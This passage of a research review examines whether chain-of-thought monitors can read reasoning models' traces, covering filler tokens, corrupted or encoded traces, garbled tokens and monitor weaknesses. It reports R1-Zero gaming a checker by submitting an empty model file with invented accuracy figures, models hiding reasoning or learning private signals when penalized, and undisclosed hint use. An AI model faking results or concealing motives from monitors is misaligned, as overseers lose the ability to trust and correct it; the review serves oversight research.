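The restriction to parallel work makes sense. The model can use extra dots to check many combinations of numbers at once, but it can't use a dot to pass the result of one step to the next, as it can by writing the result down.

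By 2026, some models could benefit from filler without special training. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic, with no reasoning allowed. They inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before each answer. This filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem. The prompt included ten worked examples in the same format.

| Model | Four-digit multiplication without filler | With filler | Multi-step arithmetic without filler | With filler |
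|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 11.0% | 9.7% |

With filler, DeepSeek V3.2, a later relative of R1, gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on multi-step arithmetic. Results also depended on the type of filler. Random tokens, the type most like garbled text, helped Claude Opus 4.5 with multi-step arithmetic but not with multiplication. Lists of animals or colors reduced a newer Qwen model's multiplication accuracy to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped using the short answer format.

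The gains from filler don't always come from extra work on the question. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped after the researchers blocked it from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, including the question. It may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

These results make it plausible that unreadable text gives a model extra processing steps, but this seems a poor explanation for garbled text in long traces. A model that has to answer at once has very few tokens to compute with, so a hundred more can make a difference. R1 often writes thousands of tokens of ordinary reasoning, each of which already provides the same processing, so another fifty meaningless ones are unlikely to matter.

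Training didn't strengthen the effect of filler either. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The model developed strong preferences for certain fillers, such as names of colors and fruits, but gained no lasting advantage from using them. Fine-tuning on examples with filler also failed. The study covered only one model and two arithmetic tasks, but it is the nearest thing to a test of whether R1-Zero's kind of training would teach a model to compute while writing meaningless text.

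The same researchers tried to make the model hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another, using incentives such as a reward for keeping the second trace short. It never did so, and instead found easier ways to raise its reward, such as padding the first trace so that the second took up a smaller share of the total. In a separate test that rewarded traces for misleading a weaker model, it did learn a simple private signal, using only readable text. It wrote the right answer early, added "wait" or "however", and then argued for a wrong one, which it ignored when giving its final answer.

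### Models that learn from the wrong traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The correct traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line. For the corrupted version, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each example contained a maze, its correct path, and a search through a different maze.

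A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with correct traces and 83.3% for one trained with swapped traces. On some unfamiliar types of maze, the model trained with swapped traces did much better than the one trained with correct traces. So text can greatly improve a model's accuracy without describing how to solve the problem.

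Further training with GRPO raised the swapped model's score to 99.5%, but none of its traces became valid. In another model, trained on correct traces from a different type of maze, GRPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Outcome training improved this model's answers while its reasoning got worse. The invalid traces were still neat lists of search steps, not garbled text.

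A later study by an overlapping group found a limit. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that need a known number of operations, up to 15 in the training set.

| Problems | Correct traces | Traces swapped between problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes of the type used in training | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Word problems with up to 15 operations | 100.0% | 81.7% |
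| Word problems with exactly 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Word problems with 20 operations | 83.3% | 16.5% |

With swapped traces, the model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven. By 20 operations, it did about as well as always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. A model can apparently do a few steps internally while writing irrelevant text, but it needs relevant text for a long chain of steps.

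The mazes may be an exception because the answer is a long list of moves, so the model can do some of the work while writing it, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number. But the model trained on paths alone scored poorly, which shows that the irrelevant traces contributed something.

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged traces less severely, by shuffling the tokens in some of the sentences. These traces are more like ones in which garbled passages interrupt ordinary reasoning. With 10% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 83.9% of the 20-operation problems, about the same as with clean traces, even though none of its own traces passed the checks. With 30% shuffled, it solved 43.5%. The model can thus do well when traces contain some nonsense that serves no purpose, as long as enough sound reasoning remains.

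These models learned from corrupted text from the start, whereas R1 began with V3-Base's knowledge of ordinary language. Still, Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. But the questions given to R1 usually need many dependent steps, so the word problems, where irrelevant text couldn't replace reasoning, are the better guide.

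### Detecting a code

Researchers can train a model to reason in coded text. Fang and Marks studied a model trained to reason in a cipher and reconstructed its hidden reasoning from its internal states. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces in which substitutes from a fixed codebook replaced numbers and important words. The model learned to write these traces, but keeping its accuracy high was fairly hard.

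They built this model to test three measurements, each of which compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the trace. Necessity measures the effect of removing the trace, paraphrasability that of rewording it, and substantivity that of replacing it with equally long reasoning about some unrelated task. The formula for necessity is

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{none}}\right)}$$

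Here p_orig is the probability of the answer with the original trace and p_none its probability without a trace. If removing the trace lowers the probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. If the probability stays the same, the score is 0.

| Type of trace | Remove it | Reword it | Replace it with an irrelevant trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | Answer becomes less likely | Little change | Less likely |
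| Encoded reasoning | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Internalised reasoning | Less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc reasoning | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

In tests on three puzzle tasks, each measurement detected the kind of model it was designed for, although some signals were slow to appear or faded with more training.

Because the necessity score uses logarithms, a fall in confidence from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, nearly as high as a fall from 90% to 10%. If a model is almost certain of its answer, slight confusion about a missing trace can look like strong dependence on the trace. Liu and colleagues also warn that removing or replacing a trace may push some models further from familiar text than others and inflate their scores. To reduce this problem, they compare each altered model with the original.

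These measurements could help with R1 if researchers changed only the unreadable passages. They could reword shorthand and translate Chinese. Garbled text has no known meaning to preserve, so they could replace it with different garbled text of the same length. If the answer became less likely, the particular tokens would matter, as expected if the text were a code.

### Catching garbled tokens as they appear

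The most direct evidence about naturally occurring nonsense comes from another AI company's reasoning model, Zyphra's 8-billion-parameter ZAYA1-8B. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that during development, the model sometimes inserted a random token into otherwise normal reasoning. In one trace about brackets, a stray Chinese character appears between "Then outer parentheses" and "might not be needed", and the sentence continues as if the character weren't there.

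Zyphra's researchers stopped the model at such tokens and looked at the alternatives. The most likely next token was a sensible continuation, often "the". The three most likely tokens typically had about 70% of the probability between them, and the rest was spread over a great many unlikely ones. There can be so many rare tokens that one of them comes up now and then, even though each is very unlikely. For instance, if 100,000 tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, the chance of getting one of them is 1%.

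The researchers then used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens with extremely low probabilities. In their worst test version of the model, this cut the share of responses with suspected gibberish from 19.9% to 0.1%.

The stray tokens look like damage that can turn into vestigial text. Later text mostly ignored them, but the researchers found that training was likely to reinforce them when they appeared in successful traces. The SPAR experiments fit this account because the nonsense in them mostly replaced filler.

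Zyphra's program flagged only rare tokens to which the model had given a probability well below that of a random pick from the vocabulary. A model that had learned a code would give its code words high probabilities, so this method would miss them. The result explains one kind of nonsense but can't rule out a learned code, which would be the most worrying kind for monitoring.

### What carries over to R1

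Nobody has published a removal test on R1's own garbled text. Jose and Bernick both worked with QwQ. The garbled R1 traces came from a server that probably ran the model badly, so the most likely explanation for them is plain damage. Their nonsense can run on for whole phrases, unlike ZAYA1's single stray tokens. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* separates brief, recoverable gibberish from persistent breakdowns, which it links to causes such as corrupted memory and numerical errors. R1's passages look more like the persistent kind, although the model recovered in time to write a clear answer.

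A private code is the least likely explanation for R1's garbled text. The words look almost random, while a code needs some regularity, and R1 did better on the same questions when it wrote clearly. Even the shorthand in DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the obvious possible purpose of saving tokens, saved none when 1a3orn counted them in *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*. The repeated English words in o3's traces are more likely to have private meanings than anything researchers have found in R1.

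Language mixing and shorthand are different. R1's answer can depend on an intermediate result written in Chinese just as it can on one written in English, but that wouldn't mean the result has to be in Chinese.

To find the source of the garbled text, researchers could give R1 one of Jose's traces up to the first garbled word, on a server known to run the model properly, and look up the probability of that word. They would use the first garbled word because a model that has already seen several lines of nonsense may reasonably predict more. A tiny probability would suggest a problem with the sampler or the server, while a high one would mean that R1 had learned to write the word there. In that case, it would be worth deleting the passage and retraining the model to find out whether R1 needs it.

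## Whether a monitor can read motives from such traces

A monitor has to notice when a model does something its developers or users would object to, and ideally find out what led the model to do it. This doesn't require following every step of a trace, so a trace with garbled passages may be good enough. Even a fluent trace may leave out the information the monitor needs.

### The argument for monitoring

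The case that Korbak and colleagues make for monitoring comes down to three premises:

1. A model can do a sufficiently hard task only by writing down part of its reasoning.
2. A monitor can understand what the model writes.
3. The text reflects what drives the model's action.

The first premise follows from how little a model can compute per token, which forces it to use the text as working memory. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that models often followed a simple hint toward an answer without disclosing the hint. When the hint was complicated enough to need working out, they chose the hinted answer hardly more often than with no hint. This is what one would expect if they couldn't work out complicated hints silently, though they may just have found those hints easier to ignore.

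This premise applies better to plans than to motives. Breaking into a computer network takes many dependent steps, and a model would have to write some of them down, but deciding to do it may take only one. Korbak and colleagues warn that the incriminating reasoning could stay inside the model while the trace contains only harmless steps. They also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. So a monitor looking for motives depends largely on what they call propensity, a model's tendency to think out loud even when it doesn't have to.

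Unreadable text mainly threatens the second premise, that people can read the traces. Korbak and colleagues expect this to hold by default because models learn to write from human text, but they say drift under outcome-based reinforcement learning is one of the things that could change it.

### Chinese in an English trace

Coherent Chinese in a trace hinders only monitors that can't read it. A program that searches for "cheat" will miss 作弊, which means the same thing, but a language-model monitor can usually read both.

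Nobody appears to have measured how well monitors detect misbehavior in traces that switch between Chinese and English. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* leaves for future work the question of whether AI monitors can understand traces that people can't.

The closest large study is *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues. They tested 16 models in 13 languages by adding a misleading hint to each question. When a model gave the hinted answer, its trace lacked an honest account of the hint's influence 95.9% of the time.

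But this measures the models' honesty rather than a monitor's ability to read other languages, and the definition of dishonesty is broad. In one published example, the hint is an instruction to calculate the answer's letter from two undefined numbers, K and Q. Qwen3-32B works out the right answer from chemistry, writes that it should now apply the instruction, makes up values for K and Q, and submits the wrong letter. Onyame and colleagues count this as a failure because the model chose the values to suit the hint, although a monitor could still see where the wrong answer came from.

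The language of a trace may also affect how much the model relies on it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares eight languages and finds that, on questions that test knowledge, models rely on their traces for more answers in languages with less training text. It finds no such trend on reasoning questions. Chinese and English both have plenty of training text, so this result gives little reason to expect Chinese traces to be less faithful than English ones.

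However, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models usually answered more accurately when given English translations of Swahili or Telugu traces instead of the originals. If models acting as monitors also do better with English traces, translating traces before they read them might help, and this would be easy to test.

### Drifted words, shorthand and garbled text

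A monitor can misread drifted vocabulary without noticing. o3's "watchers" (its overseers) and "Redwood" look normal to anyone who doesn't know its other traces, whereas a Chinese sentence stands out. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares such language to Llanito, the mix of English and Spanish spoken in Gibraltar, which suits its speakers better than outsiders. The comparison fits language mixing better than o3's vocabulary, because anyone who knows English and Spanish can follow much of Llanito, but no dictionary lists o3's meaning of "Redwood".

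Developers could give a monitor a glossary or earlier traces from the same model. There appear to be no published figures on how much words whose meanings have drifted reduce detection, or how much a glossary would help. The question is less pressing for R1 because nobody has found drift like o3's in its traces.

Shorthand is easier to read, but a shorter trace may contain less. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, applied eight methods to Qwen3-4B, four that shorten its reasoning and four that encourage more reflection. With methods that produced longer output, the model more often mentioned a misleading cue in its prompt (a correlation of 0.63) and less often followed one without mentioning it (−0.63). If each method counts as one data point, correlations of this size could be due to chance. The study varied length rather than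 grammar, so it doesn't show that a monitor has trouble with sentences that lack verbs.

Garbled text is the most direct threat to the second premise, and the harm depends on where it falls. If it covers 5% of a trace at random places, a single mention of the model's motive has about a 5% chance of being lost. If the motive appears in five separate places, the chance of losing all five is about three in ten million. But in Jose's study, R1's garbled passages mostly came near the end of the trace, where a model tends to settle on what to do.

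A monitor could instead treat any garbled text as a warning sign. This would have flagged about a fifth of the traces in Jose's R1 run on Targon, all of them on ordinary science questions, and none on Novita's server. Korbak and colleagues point out that even frequent false alarms may be acceptable if the developer can easily discard the flagged response and sample another. This approach still doesn't reveal the motive, and as with mixed languages, nobody appears to have measured how often monitors miss misbehavior when part of the trace is garbled.

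### Monitors also struggle with readable traces

Roytburg and colleagues found that a small model raised fewer false alarms about mathematical errors when the traces were more useful to weak models. This is some evidence that clarity helps monitors, but monitors have also performed poorly when language wasn't the problem.

Yang and colleagues gave six reasoning models multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and ethics that included cues pointing to a wrong answer. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then read the responses and flagged suspected misbehavior. The percentages below are shares of all responses, averaged over eight kinds of cue.

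| Monitored model | Followed the cue without being flagged | Kept its answer but was flagged |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | 1.2% | 30.6% |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 2.8% | 44.4% |
| R1 distillation, 14B | 3.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5% | 58.7% |

The low figures for missed cases look better than they are. The formula multiplies the share of answers that followed the cue by the share of responses the monitor didn't flag. The models switched to the cued answer roughly 20% to 27% of the time, so a figure of 3.6% for the 14-billion-parameter distillation implies that the monitor flagged something like 85% of all responses. A monitor that flagged 85% of responses at random would get the same score.

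OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* avoids this by multiplying the true positive rate (the share of misbehavior the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of good behavior it doesn't flag). A perfect monitor scores 1, while one that flags 85% of responses at random scores 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13.

A monitor can also understand the text and still draw the wrong conclusion. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model openly relied on answer metadata in its prompt, and the monitor accepted this as reasonable.

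In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test of expertise. Two DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B analyzed code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, trace, answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have matched by always choosing "correct". Across all three models, the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it unanimously accepted, the model wrote that hidden null characters would make a program copy too much text into memory. The explanation was clear but wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

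The jury judged whether the analysis was right, which is different from detecting bad intentions. In a second study, Li, Ma and colleagues had a monitor identify answers that had changed after a hint from an authority. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. To show that reading a trace helps, researchers therefore need to compare the monitor with one given only the model's answers or actions.

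### Could people read R1's reasoning when it misbehaved?

The clearest published examples come from R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up programs, with tools for running code and reading files. Each task had an honest solution but also offered opportunities to cheat. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases, the highest rate of the 13 models, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

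In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the program that would check its work and realized that the program wouldn't open the trained model file. It then submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. According to Thaman, R1-Zero described this in its trace as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". An excerpt that appears to come from the same run continues, "I can generate plausible metrics based on the class distribution."

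This is plain English, and anyone who knows the task can see what R1-Zero was doing. Its stated reason is harder to interpret. It doesn't mention deceiving anyone, so a monitor that searched for malicious language would probably miss it, but one that checked whether the reported figures came from a real calculation would catch it.

Across the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification. Thaman concludes that the other 28% would evade a monitor that reads traces, but a trace might describe the cheating without justifying it. If R1-Zero justified its cheating at the same rate, it cheated without justification in about 4% of all cases. Thaman doesn't attribute the missing justifications to illegible text, but also doesn't report legibility scores, and the published excerpts are probably among the clearer ones.

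Thaman identified the cheating by checking logs of commands and files and independently recalculating the results. This didn't require a readable trace, but it couldn't show why the model had cheated.

Most of the evidence on R1 itself comes from tests with hints, some of which invite a mild form of cheating. For example, in *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) told models that someone had obtained the correct answer through unauthorized access to the answer key. The hinted answer was always wrong, so a model that switched to it had probably used the hint. When hints changed R1's answer, a simple keyword search found related words such as "professor", "grader" or "unauthorized" in 95.5% of those traces. This wouldn't be possible if R1 usually hid its use of hints in Chinese or garbled text.

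R1 also did well on the Google DeepMind test for legibility and coverage. Its legibility was near-perfect, and it scored 98.1% for including the reasoning needed to reach the answer. No trace from any model scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The judge noted that R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The test included only correct answers to difficult questions, so it doesn't show how R1 writes when it cheats. But together with Young's results, it suggests that illegibility is not the main obstacle to monitoring R1.

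### Whether R1 discloses what influenced it

The third premise is a bigger problem. Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen found in 2025 that R1 disclosed a hint in only 39% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Young found a rate of 74.8% in 2026.

Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made R1 more likely to discuss them. The judge also used a broader definition of disclosure, and the version of R1 on OpenRouter may have changed. These differences are large enough that the two figures don't show an improvement over time.

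Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young's alternative method counted most traces with a matching phrase as faithful and gave 94.8% for the same R1 responses. The stricter judge counted a trace as faithful only if it depended on the hint to reach its answer. So in about a fifth of these cases, R1 probably mentioned the hint without presenting it as the reason for its choice. For example, it might note that a professor favors B, analyze the question as if that didn't matter, and then choose B. A monitor could see the hint in such a trace without being able to tell that the hint had decided the answer.

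How often models disclose a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Across Young's 12 models, the disclosure rate was 79.4% for the unauthorized answer key but 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. These results suggest that a monitor could detect rule-breaking fairly well but would miss subtler influences more often.

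Even by Young's higher figure, R1 failed to disclose a quarter of the hints that changed its answer. Hints changed its answer about 41% of the time, so roughly one hinted question in ten led to a changed answer without an honest explanation. Reading the traces is still worthwhile, because the keyword search found signs of the hint in 95.5% of them, compared with 72.5% of final answers.

### The risk in training for readability

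Rewarding clear traces can make them easier to read, but it may weaken the third premise. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be informative partly because outcome-based training doesn't reward a model for how its reasoning looks. A trace can therefore contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its final answers. R1-Zero's training had no rule about wording, which allowed unreadable text to survive but is also a reason to trust the model's reasoning.

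Training a model against bad reasoning can lead it to hide that reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalized for bad reasoning kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking traces. McCarthy and colleagues found that penalizing particular strings of text led a model to encode its reasoning. Leaving traces alone doesn't guarantee that they are accurate either, since Puduppully and colleagues applied no such pressure and their models still often reached correct answers through invalid traces.

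One could argue in DeepSeek's defense that translation and the language consistency reward changed only the form of R1's reasoning. This is almost true of the reward. It gives "I will invent the figures" and "I will calculate the figures" the same score because both are entirely in English, so it gives R1 no incentive to hide its intentions.

The language reward can still affect the content of a trace. Translating a Chinese passage into English raises the trace's language score, but so does deleting it. The accuracy reward discourages deletion if the passage helps R1 reach the right answer, but a remark about why R1 chose a shortcut may not help it do that. R1's high coverage score suggests that it still writes down most of the steps it needs, though the test wouldn't detect a missing motive. The effect is probably small, since R1 rarely uses Chinese when the question is in English.

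Translating the cold-start traces should also have preserved their content if DeepSeek-V3 did it accurately. We can't assume the same of R1's first-person style, because for some tasks DeepSeek also asked for particular content, such as attention to the user's needs. "The checker doesn't open this file" would be more informative to a monitor than "I need to help the user", because the first refers to a specific fact about the task that no general instruction about style could have supplied.

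R1's remarks about a user's needs may still help it answer, even though DeepSeek designed them. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek reports that these artificial traces made the model interpret requests more precisely, for instance by drawing attention to format requirements.

The safety reward is more worrying than the style because it covered the trace as well as the answer, so R1 could be penalized for writing down a harmful intention even if its answer was harmless. Korbak and colleagues warn about this kind of direct supervision. They also warn that showing traces to users puts pressure on companies to make the traces look acceptable. That pressure applies to DeepSeek, which shows R1's traces in full.

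It is unknown whether any of this made R1's traces less candid. Researchers could give R1-Zero and R1 the same hints, compare how often each model's traces disclose them, and then do the same with opportunities to cheat. If R1-Zero's traces disclosed more, training for readability would be one possible cause, along with the safety reward and the other differences between the two models. Testing the distilled models wouldn't settle this, because they learned from R1's already edited style.

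A developer can also make the reasoning readable after it is written, without changing the model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* proposes using a separate model to translate unreadable reasoning for the monitor. The reasoning model would get no reward for the translation, so it would have little incentive to tailor its reasoning to the monitor.

Translating a trace before the monitor reads it should work for Chinese. It also avoids controlling the language in which the model reasons, which Qi, Chen and colleagues found reduced accuracy in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. Translation is riskier for garbled text, since a translator might turn nonsense into a plausible sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about summaries, which can remove a model's hesitation or make its reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The monitor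 should therefore also receive the original.

### How much control models have over their traces

Even if training doesn't teach a model to hide its motives, the model might still hide them when it detects that it is being monitored. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tests whether models have enough control over their traces to do this. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models problems along with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words related to the problem. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Some models wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

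Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. The score of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, dropped by more than a factor of ten over its training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised control only slightly.

A model that can't avoid a few words when asked would probably struggle to remove every sign of a plan from a long trace. OpenAI acknowledges that following such instructions is only a proxy for hiding a motive, which a model might find easier or harder. Training can also teach a model to control its trace in ways that instructions can't. Puduppully and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to leave misbehavior out of their traces after fine-tuning on documents that only described a monitor.

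Low control doesn't imply legibility, because a model that can't change its reasoning style on request may normally write either clear English or nonsense. Vocabulary drift, stray tokens and switches to Chinese don't require an intention to hide anything, so a model could develop all of them while its control score falls. Low control may even make illegibility harder to fix, because a model that fails to follow a request for lowercase letters may also fail to follow one for plain English. Developers would then have to use training, constrained decoding or translation.

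OpenAI found that models' control over their reasoning traces falls with reinforcement learning, but GPT-6 Astra's control rose during training. Simple faults in R1's traces, such as an occasional Chinese sentence, are easier for a monitor to handle than a fluent trace from a model that can choose what to leave out.
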